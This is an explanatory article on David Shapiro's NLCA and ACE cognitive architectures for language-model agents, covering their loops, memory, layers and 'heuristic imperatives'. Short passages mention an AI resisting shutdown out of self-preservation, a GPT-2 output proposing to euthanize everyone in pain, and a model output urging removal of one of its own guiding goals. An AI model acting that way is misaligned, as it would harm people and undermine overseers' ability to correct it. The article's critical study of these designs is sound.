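# David Shapiro's cognitive architectures for language-model agents: NLCA and the ACE framework

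## Shapiro's starting point and the Natural Language Cognitive Architecture

David Shapiro is a systems engineer and writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who has proposed two designs for autonomous agents, which are software or robots that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Both designs use a language model, a neural network that continues or answers text, for reasoning. They add memory and fixed routes for passing text from one step to the next. The Natural Language Cognitive Architecture (NLCA) of 2021 connects two loops of these steps through a shared database. The Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE) framework of 2023 stacks six layers and places ethical principles in the top one.

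Shapiro came to the subject from IT operations. In a self-description on the blog beSpacific, he says he began experimenting with AI in 2009 and left a career in large-scale infrastructure and automation in early 2023 to work on AI full time. His first design reflects this background. Small services pass documents to one another, with a database at the center, and the software logs everything.

Shapiro set out this design in *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, which Barnes & Noble Press published on 14 July 2021. In the subtitle, he presents it as a prototype of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can. He published two more books in 2022. *Benevolent By Design* is about machines that would hold to moral principles without outside control, and *Symphony of Thought* is about the software needed to approximate human planning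 and self-correction. By then he had begun to write about "artificial cognitive entities". In his forum post *AGI vs ACE*, he explains that he uses the term because the aim is to build an entity that thinks and to measure its intelligence afterwards. Shapiro, Li and colleagues (2023), writing from a laboratory at Clemson University, presented the ACE framework in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*.

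### Language models and cognitive architectures

NLCA ran on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Users steer the model with a prompt, which is text that may contain instructions, facts, questions or values. Shapiro designed NLCA around three weaknesses of GPT-3. First, the model kept nothing between calls, which he compares to severe amnesia, so each call had to supply all the background again. Second, it could handle only a few paragraphs before its answers became incoherent. Third, it confabulated, producing fluent statements whether or not they were true. When Shapiro asked for places to visit in Apex, North Carolina, the list included the Paine Art Center and Gardens, which is in Wisconsin. He supposed that the list might be out of date.

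Shapiro's solution was to split a large task into many small prompts and feed the answer to one into the next, a technique known as prompt chaining. Some prompts stay fixed, such as those that state values. Others are templates that the software fills in, and others consist almost entirely of text the model has just produced. Shapiro turned to an older branch of AI for a way to determine which prompt comes next and what goes into it.

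A cognitive architecture specifies which parts a thinking system has (memory, planning, control) and how they pass information. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) adds the condition that the memories, processes and interfaces do not depend on the task and that learning does not change how they connect, which helps to distinguish an architecture from an ordinary program. Shapiro's example is Soar, which he calls the most influential cognitive architecture. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created its first version in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019).

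Soar keeps a working memory of the current situation, written as small symbolic statements such as "this user likes this genre". Its long-term memory holds facts, past episodes and rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". *CogRec* (2025) describes Soar as repeating a cycle in which it takes in input, proposes possible operations, selects one, applies it and produces output. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), the best solution to the puzzle of measuring out a quantity of water with unmarked jugs takes five such cycles. When the rules do not single out an operation, Soar reaches an impasse. It then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse, and can store the solution as a new rule.

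Shapiro describes NLCA as little more than a merger of language models with this tradition, then names two differences from Soar. Soar separates short-term from long-term memory, whereas NLCA puts every record in one database and sorts them by labels and attention scores. Soar also does not model an inner monologue. If the two were people, he writes, Soar would be a fighter pilot and NLCA a philosopher. The contrast over memory is weaker than he makes it sound, because NLCA also assembles a temporary document that he himself likens to working memory. NLCA does drop the difference in format, since the temporary document is plain text and ends up in the same database as everything else.

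A larger difference is where the knowledge comes from. A Soar rule can fire only if a person or Soar's own learning has expressed its conditions in symbols. Shapiro and colleagues later listed this reliance on predefined symbols among the weaknesses of the older architectures, along with a limited ability to learn. NLCA describes the situation in English and prompts a model to infer what follows. This removes the work of writing rules, but engineers cannot read the computation inside GPT-3 as they can a Soar rule. *CogRec* combines the two approaches by keeping Soar in control and calling a language model only at an impasse. NLCA calls one at nearly every step, so it costs more to run.

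### The premise and the library

The whole design rests on the claim that people can put any thought, memory or sensation into words, so a machine that processes text can approximate any intellectual activity. Shapiro concedes that much human thought is not verbal, but he argues that the brain's wordless inner code, which he calls "mentalese" after the psychologist Steven Pinker, can be translated into words. Novelists, for example, convey all five senses, dreams and private reasoning in print. Shapiro does not regard walking as an intellectual task, so the claim does not cover it.

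This argument is insufficient because being able to describe a line of thought afterwards does not show that manipulating descriptions will produce it. Shapiro's own example of smells, for which English has few words, also suggests that some detail is lost when thoughts are put into language. The objection has less force for the tasks he had in mind, mostly conversation, advice and research, because their inputs and outputs are text.

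Shapiro also favors working in language because people can read it. Every intermediate step in NLCA leaves a document, and he concludes that such a machine cannot hide its intentions. That conclusion is too strong, because the documents show only what each prompt received and returned, not how the model got from one to the other. Shapiro himself elsewhere calls the inside of a language model a black box.

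Shapiro illustrates the design with a philosopher locked in a library that has no doors or windows and holds every book ever written. Letters arrive through a slot, and the philosopher consults the books, accumulates notes and sends a reply. Between letters, the philosopher keeps a diary that never leaves the room. The correspondence represents NLCA's outer loop, and the diary represents its inner loop.

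### The outer loop: context, corpus, output

The outer loop deals with the outside world. It follows the input, processing and output cycle of robotics, except that each stage is a text document.

The input document is the context, a plain description of the current situation. For a chatbot, the last few messages are enough. Speech-recognition software can supply a transcript, and image-annotation software can turn a camera feed into sentences. In Shapiro's trials, short contexts worked best, as long as they included every relevant fact.

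The software uses the context to compile the corpus, the document that corresponds to the philosopher's notes. With one group of prompts, the model summarizes the context and describes the mood of the people in it and what they want. With another, it lists the questions the situation raises. A question-answering service looks up the answers in the database, and the software adds the questions, answers and related memories to the corpus. A further prompt, the constitution, contains values and rules and is used to add moral judgements. The finished corpus may be a labelled list or a paragraph of prose. It may contain contradictions, which Shapiro found less troublesome than one might expect.

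In the output stage, a last prompt, usually with a few worked examples, turns the corpus into a chat message, an email or an instruction. A robot would need extra software to convert "walk towards the car but stop one metre away" into movements, and Shapiro advised against connecting NLCA to physical machinery any time soon. The software stores context, corpus and output together so anyone can later check what the system received and what it produced from it.

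One of the book's cases follows a home device with cameras. The context reads, in substance, that Sally has spent eight hours on the couch, has mostly watched a crime show, has eaten a few packaged foods and has not spoken. GPT-3, when Shapiro prompted it for inferences, returned four:

1. Sally is not feeling well.
2. She has no job, or she would be outside or at her computer.
3. She has not left the couch for eight hours.
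4. She is depressed, because she has said nothing.

The inference about the job is a guess, and a poor one if the day is a Sunday. The context didn't include the date, which is why Shapiro usually writes the date and time into the corpus. He also advises against copying the inferences straight into the corpus. Each should first become a question for the database, such as whether Sally mentioned feeling ill yesterday, whether she is employed, or what the stored documents list as signs of depression. Only the answers belong in the corpus. The book's example stops there, without a final output, but the next step would be an output prompt that reads those answers and writes a remark to Sally, or perhaps gives a reason for not making one.

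In a second case, leaving out one fact changed GPT-3's recommendation. Karl has promised to bring dinner home, but his daughter Clara needs a lift to swim practice in the opposite direction. When given the facts that a parent must stay at the practice and that Karl's wife has a car, GPT-3 recommended that he take Clara and leave dinner to his wife. Without the rule about parents, it proposed that he drop Clara off and fetch dinner himself. Good reasoning in these examples depends on retrieving the relevant facts first.

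### The shared database

The two loops exchange information only through a shared database, where each writes its documents and draws on the other's. This lets the outer loop answer at conversational speed while the inner loop works at its own pace. Shapiro recommends that both loops write to the database but that only the question-answering service read from it. He notes that NLCA can run without a database, but it will have lost the beginning of a short conversation by the end.

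The store holds the system's own experiences (contexts, corpora, outputs and the products of the inner loop) and outside knowledge such as news, books and encyclopedia entries. Shapiro began by loading Wikipedia and news feeds. He came to think that short factual reminders were enough, because the model had already learned a great deal in training. He thought these reminders were useful mainly for recent or local matters and for reducing confabulation. He settled on eight fields for each record after much trial and error.

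| Field | What it holds | Use in the design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | The text, preferably less than a paragraph | Fits the model's small text window |
| Type | Context, corpus, dossier, news, book and so on | Tells experience, speculation and outside fact apart |
| Created time | When the record entered the store | Puts events in order; favours recent memories |
| Accessed time | When the software last retrieved it | Reveals neglected memories |
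| Access count | How often the software has retrieved it | Reveals memories that are still new |
| Identifier | A unique code | Links records to one another |
| Title | A very short summary | Makes searching cheaper |
| Source | A web address or other origin | Allows a check on credibility |

The inner loop uses the two times and the access count to direct attention. Type and source help determine how far to trust information. Shapiro's rule is to trust but verify. The system should give a medical journal more credit than an anonymous blog post, and if a source later proves unreliable, it should lower its trust in what it learned there. None of the eight fields records how far to believe a claim, but Shapiro suggests that builders might add one.

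### The inner loop: from search to dossier

No message sets the inner loop going. It runs continuously and has to find its own subject matter, which it does by scoring every memory on three signals. Shapiro scales each signal to lie between 0 and 1:

- Recency is 1 for the newest memory and 0 for the oldest.
- Novelty is 1 for a memory with an access count of zero and 0 for the one with the highest count.
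- Neglect is 1 for the memory that has gone longest without retrieval and 0 for the one retrieved last.

The attention score is the plain sum, recency + novelty + neglect, so no memory can exceed 3. Take two memories, A and B, recorded a second apart and not yet opened. A is the newer and scores 3.0; B scores, say, 2.9. The loop picks A and works on it. A is still the newest, so its recency stays at 1.0, but its neglect falls to 0 and its novelty slips to 0.9. With A now at 1.9, B goes next. (The 0.9 assumes that some other memory has an access count of ten. If one retrieval were the highest count in the store, the novelty of A would fall to 0.)

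The formula has some consequences that the book does not spell out. An unopened memory always scores at least 2, and a memory that the loop has just opened always scores below 2, so the loop cannot stay on one subject while anything remains unopened. Importance is also not part of the sum. A fire alarm and a remark about the weather, recorded in the same second, get practically the same score, and only the work done after selection can show that one of them matters. Shapiro acknowledges this when he describes the search as blind to topic. His discussion of the database is less consistent with the formula. He suggests there that frequent retrieval may mark a memory as important and worth more thought, but the formula lowers the score of such a memory. He calls the formula naive and leaves better ones to further research.

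Shapiro tried adding a danger signal but gave it up because he didn't want NLCA to be preoccupied with its own survival. A machine that feared for its survival might resist being switched off.

The book illustrates the steps after the search with a neighbour's car. Suppose the outer loop has recorded that Bill next door has bought a neon-orange Audi. The memory is recent and unopened, so it scores high. The software reduces it to a kernel, a brief statement of the topic, and uses the kernel to collect related memories and facts, such as what else the database contains about Bill. It then uses prompts to generate questions and hypotheses, such as how much the car cost, whether Bill is having a midlife crisis and whether he is getting divorced. The software compiles the facts, questions and guesses into a document called a dossier and stores it. When Bill next appears in a context, the outer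 loop can retrieve the dossier and use it in talking to him.

Dossiers began as files on individual people, but Shapiro soon extended them to any subject. A project to build a moon rocket would accumulate dossiers on engines, launch pads and next steps, which later passes of the loop could build on. He expects these repeated passes to let NLCA complete work too long for a single prompt. But if the system reads its own guesses back as evidence, it could also grow more certain of them without learning anything. The divorce, for example, is pure conjecture stored alongside facts, and little besides the "dossier" label prevents a later prompt from treating it as known.

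### Where the design breaks

Shapiro developed the present form of NLCA after an earlier design failed. He had tried to imitate a stream of consciousness by putting thoughts and inferences into a running queue, where each could trigger others, but they branched and linked back to one another, and their number grew exponentially. He replaced the stream with the corpus, a single document assembled in sequence. As a similar safeguard, the inner loop skips dossiers when it searches for new kernels, so a finished dossier cannot become the starting point for another, though the software may still consult it as related material.

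When Shapiro put too much into the corpus, GPT-3's output missed the point or made no sense, a failure he calls corpus contamination. Summarising helped but lost detail. One chat log of over a thousand characters was reduced to 107 characters on how each participant felt. Errors could also spread along a chain of prompts. In one case, an error code got into a chat log and from there into the corpus. It prompted the model to write computer code, later prompts received that code as input, and the final output was gibberish. Checks between steps would catch some of these errors, but every check adds complexity and computation.

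NLCA was also expensive to run, since a single corpus could take dozens of prompts and sometimes hundreds. Search could add to the cost, because a question may bear on hundreds of records among millions, and having a language model read and summarise each one soon becomes too expensive. Shapiro filtered in stages, using a fast search engine to cut millions of records to a few thousand and a slower method to narrow those down. He also suggested trying dossiers and recent records first. Many question-answering tools of the time looked for the single best document, but the best answer was often spread across several. Shapiro regarded search as one of the hardest parts of building NLCA, and the rest of the system probably could not work well without it, given how one missing rule affected the advice for Karl.

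Several of these limits have eased. Models of 2025 and 2026 can read whole books in one call, so a corpus no longer has to fit into a few paragraphs. Much of the intermediate reasoning that NLCA spread over separate prompts now happens inside the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system with built-in thinking that spends longer on some requests than on others. Models still confabulate, and they still have amnesia in that they carry nothing over between calls unless surrounding software stores the material and puts it back into the prompt, which is the job Shapiro gave to the shared database.

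## The six layers of the Autonomous Cognitive Entity framework

NLCA's outer loop went from a description of the situation to a response, then repeated. In October 2023, Shapiro and colleagues proposed replacing it with a stack of six layers, the ACE framework. A mission starts at the top, each layer makes it more concrete, and the bottom layer acts on it. Reports on the results then travel back up the stack.

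### From loops to a stack

The stack is modeled on the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, which divides network communication into seven layers, from signals on a cable up to the programs people use. Each layer hides its details from the one above, so a programmer can write an email program without knowing whether the messages will travel by wire or radio. Shapiro and colleagues want the same separation inside an agent, so that the part that plans a patient's care does not have to deal with the joint angles of a robot arm. A layer may contain several models, databases and other services working in parallel.

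The OSI layers are not ranked by authority. An email program, for example, has no control over the cable. For a ranking, Shapiro and colleagues draw on defense in depth, the security practice of placing several barriers around whatever needs protection. They take from it the idea of privilege separation, in which each part of a system has only the powers its job requires. In ACE, control flows downward and information flows upward. The analogy is loose, because defense in depth works by making an intruder who passes one barrier face another guarding the same thing. The ACE layers do different jobs, and a bad strategy goes straight to a layer that is supposed to help carry it out.

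The design is also "cognition-first". Shapiro and colleagues argue that closed loops of perception and action suit simple reactions but tie reasoning too closely to the present moment. They want planning and reflection to be possible without a body, and only the bottom layer acts on the world. Several of the higher layers still receive outside information, so the separation applies to action more than to perception.

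### What each layer does

| Layer | Receives | Produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aspirational | Read-only information from the other layers | Missions and moral judgements |
| Global Strategy | Missions and judgements; news and other facts about the surroundings | Strategy documents |
| Agent Model | Strategy documents; readings from the agent's own hardware and software | The strategy, adjusted to what the agent can do |
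| Executive Function | The adjusted strategy, with the mission and its context | A project roadmap |
| Cognitive Control | The roadmap; live readings; reports of success or failure | One task at a time; feedback to Executive Function |
| Task Prosecution | A task, with a method and definitions of success and failure | Actions; reports of success or failure |

Shapiro and colleagues compare the Aspirational Layer to a president who issues executive orders. For a medical agent, its mission might be to get the best possible outcome for the patient. The layer bases its judgements on a constitution, as NLCA did, and cannot observe the outside world directly. Lower layers should send it only what matters at its level, such as a moral dilemma over which task to do next. Shapiro and colleagues compare this to a person leaving dinner to rescue a kitten from a predator. Cognitive Control, near the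 bottom of the stack, therefore has to recognize a choice as a moral one before the choice reaches the layer responsible for morality.

The Global Strategy layer adapts the agent's mission to its environment. The medical agent would need different strategies in an American hospital and a rural triage center, and it might prioritize infectious disease during a pandemic. The strategy document sets out objectives, such as faster treatment, along with principles and priorities. Shapiro and colleagues also rely on this layer to keep the language model realistic. They think a model's tendency to invent things is useful for planning, as long as the prompt contains enough facts about the situation to keep the inventions relevant.

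The Agent Model then adjusts the strategy to the agent itself. It tracks the agent's current state, configuration, abilities and limits, and learns about the last two by trial and error. It also manages memory, which the shared database handles in NLCA. Episodic memory is a dated record of the agent's experiences, while declarative memory covers outside knowledge such as manuals. Shapiro and colleagues call the use of this self-knowledge "functional sentience", by which they do not mean consciousness. They place the layer third so that universal principles take precedence over the agent's concern for itself. Shapiro left a danger signal out of NLCA for a similar reason.

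Executive Function works like a project manager. Its roadmap lists tasks, resources, risks and fallback plans, with checkpoints and tests for success. Cognitive Control picks the next task from the roadmap based on urgency, importance, required resources and the agent's current state. It switches tasks when the current one is finished or looks unworkable, or when something more urgent comes up.

Task Prosecution carries out one task at a time, such as sending an email, writing code or moving a robot. It compares the result with the expected one and reports success or failure to Cognitive Control, which can try again, switch tasks or revise the plan. The usefulness of these reports depends on how success is defined. For example, if success only requires sending an email, Task Prosecution will report success even if nobody reads it.

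### Frustration and cognitive damping

Frustration is one of two functions that help Cognitive Control decide when to change course. It tracks the ratio of successes to failures, and a high rate of failure signals that the agent should try another approach or task. Shapiro and colleagues liken it to algorithms that balance repeating what has worked against exploring something new. They give no formula or threshold, though the choice of either strongly affects when the agent switches.

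An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent has succeeded 80 times and failed 20 times, a ratio of 4, and its builder has set it to change approach when the ratio falls below 1. The agent then fails to open a locked door ten times in a row, which lowers the ratio only to 80/30, or about 2.7. The ratio would fall below 1 only after 61 failures at the door. If the agent counted only its last ten attempts, six failures would be enough, but a short run of bad luck could then make it abandon a sound plan. The builder must also choose between one ratio for everything and a separate one for each task, because success at easy tasks can hide repeated failure at a hard one.

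Cognitive damping is an internal debate in which the agent weighs the pros and cons of different actions before choosing one. In engineering, damping reduces oscillation, and the debate might similarly keep an agent from switching tasks at every setback. Shapiro and colleagues do not specify how many model calls the debate takes or what ends it. The debate could also delay changes that frustration would otherwise prompt, so the builder has to decide which takes priority.

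### Bob's courtship

The paper illustrates all six layers with a character named Bob in the video game *The Sims 4*, who is controlled by software instead of a player. His job is to guide players on quests and offer them wisdom. Players need him only occasionally, so he has time for goals of his own. The README of the ACE Framework project lists software-controlled characters with their own objectives and memories among the likely uses of the design.

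Bob's Aspirational Layer gives him the mission of having a large, loving family within the limits of his moral principles. When a player's character shows romantic interest in him, Global Strategy considers her alongside the other dating options, the available jobs and the bigger homes he could buy. Its plan might be to befriend eligible partners, find well-paid work and move to a larger house. The Agent Model supplies his scores for charisma, cooking and mechanical skill. It also has a record of past kitchen fires, so it rules out complex recipes.

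Executive Function turns this into a courtship plan, with gifts to suit the woman's interests, restaurants within Bob's budget and branching dialogues. Cognitive Control puts the steps in order, so Bob introduces himself, gives her flowers, compliments her cooking, plans a dinner date and then asks her to be his girlfriend. Task Prosecution makes him walk over, speak and show the right expression.

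If the woman Bob is courting dislikes a gift, he apologizes and does not give it again. Shapiro and colleagues assign this response to Cognitive Control, but elsewhere they say that Executive Function designs tasks and Cognitive Control only selects and switches between them. Either the courtship plan already included an apology as a fallback, or Cognitive Control is doing some of the planning. The same problem arises when a restaurant is too expensive and Cognitive Control finds a cheaper one. Bob must also remember the gift the following week, and his memories belong to the Agent Model, two layers above Cognitive Control.

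If Bob burned dinner tonight, Task Prosecution would report it, and Cognitive Control could have him try again or take his date to a restaurant. Later plans would change only after the Agent Model had recorded the failure and lowered its estimate of his cooking. Shapiro and colleagues do not specify how many failures establish a limit. One burned dinner might mean that Bob cooks badly, or only that the recipe was difficult. If the Agent Model concluded too soon that he cooks badly, he would stop cooking and never get the practice that could prove it wrong.

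In the paper's example, none of the six layers includes Bob's actual job of helping players. If a player asked for directions during the dinner date, Cognitive Control would have to weigh the request against a roadmap that doesn't cover it.

### Contradictions in the wiring

According to Shapiro and colleagues, the Aspirational Layer has the highest privilege and can change any other layer, but its output goes exclusively to Global Strategy. If its power is indirect, it can change the agent's behavior only by issuing a new mission or judgement, which must pass through the layers in between, and any of them could garble it. If its power is direct, it needs a separate connection to each layer, for example to stop Task Prosecution in the middle of an action, but the paper does not describe such connections.

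Global Strategy also facilitates the read-only access through which the Aspirational Layer, at the top, observes the other layers. A fault in Global Strategy could therefore distort both the orders going down and the reports that would have revealed the fault. A builder who wants the Aspirational Layer to oversee the others reliably would have to let it read their records directly.

Shapiro and colleagues write that the output of Task Prosecution, the bottom layer, goes exclusively into the environment, yet the layer also reports to Cognitive Control. The two statements agree if "output" covers only actions and commands, and reports are separate. The same reading works for the Agent Model and Executive Function, whose output supposedly goes only downward even though feedback is meant to travel up the whole stack. It does not resolve the contradiction about the Aspirational Layer's power over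 the other layers, because an order to change another layer is a command.

iACEui, one attempt to build the framework, separates control messages from data messages. According to GWSzeto's description of its code, each layer has four message queues. Control messages arrive from the layer above through one queue and leave for the layer below through another. Data messages travel upward through the other two. This solves Task Prosecution's problem, but each layer exchanges messages only with its neighbors, so the Aspirational Layer still cannot communicate directly with any layer below the one next to it.

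Shapiro and colleagues list missions from the Aspirational Layer and context from Global Strategy among the inputs to Executive Function, although neither layer sends its output there directly. The layers in between could forward everything they receive, which would make the text grow at every step, or summarize it and lose detail, as NLCA did.

### Cost, delay and errors

According to GWSzeto, when a layer in iACEui receives a message, it first generates reasoning about it, then generates a control message and a data message separately. If each of these takes one model call, a mission needs up to 18 calls to pass through six layers, about a dozen of which must run in sequence. Each middle layer also turns one incoming message into two outgoing ones. If it did this for reports as well as orders, the number of messages would multiply, as thoughts did in Shapiro's abandoned stream of consciousness.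 A builder needs a rule for when a layer should send no message.

Measurements on other systems give a rough idea of how much ACE's layers might add to cost and running time. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent versions of one system. The multi-agent version made 1.70 times as many model calls and cost 2.02 times as much per query, but it took only 1.31 times as long because its agents worked at the same time. ACE would benefit less from parallel work, since each layer must wait for the one above when a new mission comes down. But more calls do not always mean more delay. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a group of small agents took 7.9 seconds per query, while a single agent using a model of the same size took 21.8. The single agent reread the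 whole conversation at every turn, whereas the group worked with short prompts. An ACE builder could get some of the same benefit by giving each layer only the text it needs.

Dividing work among agents improves results only on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent teams on equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking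 up the recipe took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

Giving someone flowers in a game is more like crafting a wall than analyzing a company. The comparison is imperfect because Kim and colleagues did not test ACE's division of work by level of abstraction. They also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent's success rate on a task exceeded about 45%, so using all six layers for simple jobs may become harder to justify as models improve.

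Errors can pass down the layers along with the plans. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted false information into six kinds of multi-agent systems that answered questions. When every agent that read the shared input received the same falsehood, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. A single agent's error may do more damage in ACE, because the other agents in those tests could still have correct information. If Global Strategy wrongly recorded that Bob's date was allergic to flowers, the layers below would have little information to contradict it.

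Later steps can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues had language models revise one another's answers in sequence. Over chains of three models, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each model saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. This is a reason for ACE builders to pass the original mission and facts to the lower layers, even though it makes prompts longer.

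Central checking may also help. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors, measured by the extra computation that coordination failures caused, grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. The rate of failed tasks differed much less, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. In ACE, the Aspirational Layer, the layer furthest from carrying out actions, would do the checking.

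Builders could avoid much of the cost by running the upper layers rarely. Bob's mission might stay the same for the whole game, while Cognitive Control has to respond to every remark his date makes. Shapiro and colleagues describe the layers as semi-independent but don't specify when each should run. If the upper layers run too rarely, the lower ones will follow outdated plans, and Bob could keep buying gifts for someone who has left town.

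A robot about to drop a pan of hot oil cannot wait for several model calls. Cognitive Control receives live readings, so a builder could add a few lines of ordinary code there to stop the machine at once. Shapiro and colleagues left out anything like the fight-or-flight response because they did not want lower processes to "hijack" the agent. An emergency stop would be a small exception to that rule, but a physical robot would probably need one.

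## How ethical principles enter the design

The constitution in ACE's top layer developed from three purposes that Shapiro wrote for NLCA in 2021 and called the Core Objective Functions: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. In both designs, the software puts these purposes into a prompt rather than turning them into code. A language model writes a judgement based on them, and the software includes that judgement in later prompts.

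### Moral judgements in NLCA

At first, each purpose had its own prompt, which contained two worked examples, the current context and a proposed action. GPT-3 had to label the action "positive" or "negative" and explain why. It then received the three verdicts in another prompt and had to propose better actions. To show GPT-3 what he wanted, Shapiro wrote an example about Alexander, a five-year-old who is throwing his building blocks because they keep falling over. The first proposal is to ask whether he is hungry or tired, or wants to play outside. It passes the tests for suffering and prosperity but fails the one for understanding, because Alexander would not learn to control his frustration. One of the revised proposals is to help him learn to play with the blocks without getting frustrated.

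Shapiro later merged the prompts for the three purposes into the constitution, a fixed first-person text that also gives the agent an identity, a personality and some prohibitions. His example for a doctor's office forbids diagnosis but allows the agent to share medical knowledge. Shapiro gave GPT-3 a scenario in which a patient asks whether her lab results indicate cancer. GPT-3 answered that it would help her understand the results and determine with her doctor whether they indicated cancer. Shapiro thinks this lets the doctor lead, but explaining such results to a patient comes close to the forbidden diagnosis.

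The software adds these judgements to the corpus, from which the model writes its output. Purposes and prohibitions can conflict. In a sample that Shapiro wrote for his chatbot Raven, a man named Marky asks for exercises he can do with his hand in a cast. Raven first concludes that it should relieve his suffering by suggesting some, then that it cannot because the topic is medical. It declines and refers him to his doctor, so the sample teaches GPT-3 to put a specific prohibition above a general purpose.

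Shapiro and colleagues later wrote that NLCA and similar designs lack explicit layers for moral reasoning. NLCA has no such layer, but it does have a moral step. That step is weak because the constitution is only one of many contributors to the corpus, so its judgement may not affect the output, and no separate component checks the output and can stop it. The step also comes late, since NLCA works out what its values imply only after it receives a situation, whereas ACE derives the agent's missions from its values.

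### The constitution in ACE

By 2023 the Core Objective Functions had become the "heuristic imperatives", and they headed a constitution with three parts:

1. The imperatives are the same three purposes as before, each now ending with the words "in the universe".
2. A secondary framework adds more specific values. The main example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948.
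3. An optional mission statement describes the agent's job, such as advocating for a legal client.

The imperatives outrank the rest, and the agent has to pursue its mission within the ethical limits. Shapiro and colleagues chose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights partly because human rights are so common in language models' training text. They expect models to accept these values already, so naming the document should be enough to make a model apply them. Any other framework that appears in the training text could take its place. For example, a fictional character might follow the Prime Directive from *Star Trek*.

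Shapiro and his co-authors prefer a plain-text constitution to values trained into a model because people can read it and many models can share it, much as all citizens live under one national constitution. They also want to avoid the known risk that a model may learn in training to pursue something its trainers didn't intend. A written constitution doesn't remove that risk, because the model that reads it was also trained.

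### The wording of the imperatives

In machine learning, an objective function is a quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. Shapiro did not want an agent to treat suffering this way, because the surest way to bring it to zero is to end all life. His 2021 book already calls "objective function" a misnomer, and the forum thread *What is a heuristic imperative?* opens by rejecting the term as inaccurate and vague and replacing it with "heuristic imperative." A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and an imperative is a command.

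The choice of verbs serves the same aim. Shapiro and colleagues use "reduce" and "increase" instead of "minimize" and "maximize" to leave room for trade-offs. They say experiments show that careful wording is crucial, but they do not describe the experiments. Several of NLCA's own prompts still use "maximize understanding", and GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives*, a web page on the same three purposes, explains the first as guiding AI systems to "minimize harm".

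Softer verbs, such as "reduce" instead of "minimize", also limit the agent less than they appear to. If an agent cut the remaining suffering by 1% at each of 500 decisions, less than 1% of the original amount would be left. When two options are otherwise equal, Shapiro's rule is to choose the one that reduces suffering more. This amounts to minimizing suffering among the available options, so only the other two purposes could stop the agent from trying to reduce it to zero.

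The phrase "in the universe" is meant to encourage a view that includes everyone and everything. An earlier version instead referred to suffering and prosperity for "all living things" and understanding for "all intelligent entities". The new phrase is broader but no longer specifies who should prosper or understand.

### Three purposes that check one another

Shapiro added the second and third purposes after an early test in which GPT-2, given only the purpose "reduce suffering", suggested euthanizing everyone in pain. He reports only this one output and does not say how often such answers appeared, but it shows that a model can interpret the purpose this way.

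The purpose of increasing prosperity is meant to stop a machine from reducing suffering by killing, since the dead cannot prosper. The purpose of increasing understanding also discourages killing, because every death is a lost chance to learn something. Reducing suffering in turn restrains the pursuit of understanding, which on its own might lead a machine to cut open live animals. Shapiro compares the three purposes to the legs of a stool and gives them equal weight.

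Shapiro's prompt for the first purpose, reducing suffering, includes the euthanasia proposal as an example of an action to reject, because the population would soon recover and suffering would return to its earlier level. By that reasoning, killing people would be acceptable if the population never recovered. The goal of reducing suffering provides no better objection on its own, so the design depends heavily on the counterweights to rule out such proposals.

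A commenter on the LessWrong post *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment* described a case that seems to satisfy all three imperatives, in which the AI is prosperous and all-knowing and no people are left to suffer. In his longer explanations, Shapiro extends prosperity to all life and describes humans as worth studying, which answers the objection, but the post's one-sentence version includes neither point. In ACE, the Universal Declaration would supply a right to life, but it ranks below the imperatives.

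Shapiro also tested whether the purposes would keep a model's output on topic over time. *AGI Alignment Experiments* describes a twenty-round loop in which GPT-3 received a short statement of identity and goals, a summary of its output so far and an invitation to continue. With a version of GPT-3 trained only to continue text, the three purposes kept the output on the subject of ethics and AI. When the goal was to maximize humans' future freedom of action, the output drifted into a book review, and with no goal it became boastful. Shapiro concluded that the three purposes are "intrinsically stable".

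The samples support a weaker conclusion. Shapiro made one run for each combination of goal and model and judged the results by reading them. In the last round with the three purposes, the model's output stayed on topic but recommended dropping any mention of prosperity, the purpose that is supposed to rule out mass euthanasia. This had no effect because the software restored the original goals in every prompt, but a model that could edit its goals might have removed it. Shapiro wants a fixed constitution to prevent this kind of moral drift, although he also suggests that NLCA could one day amend its own.

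### Duties, outcomes and human rights

Shapiro and colleagues want to combine duty-based ethics, which judges an action by whether it follows a moral rule, with outcome-based ethics, which judges it by its results. They find rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics insufficient because they give a machine nothing to strive for. They also reject a single mathematically defined goal, citing the thought experiment of a machine that makes paperclips whatever the consequences. They argue that "reduce suffering" fits both approaches because it gives a machine a duty to act on and a state of the world to aim for.

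The combination favors outcome-based ethics. Suffering, prosperity and understanding are all outcomes, so the duty is to improve outcomes. That duty doesn't directly settle whether to tell a lie that would spare someone pain, a case where the two kinds of ethics conflict. Firm rules about how to treat a person have to come from the secondary framework, so their ranking matters. In Shapiro's sample for Raven, the rule against medical advice took priority over the wish to relieve Marky's pain. In ACE, legal frameworks belong to the secondary part of the constitution, so the same rule would rank below "reduce suffering".

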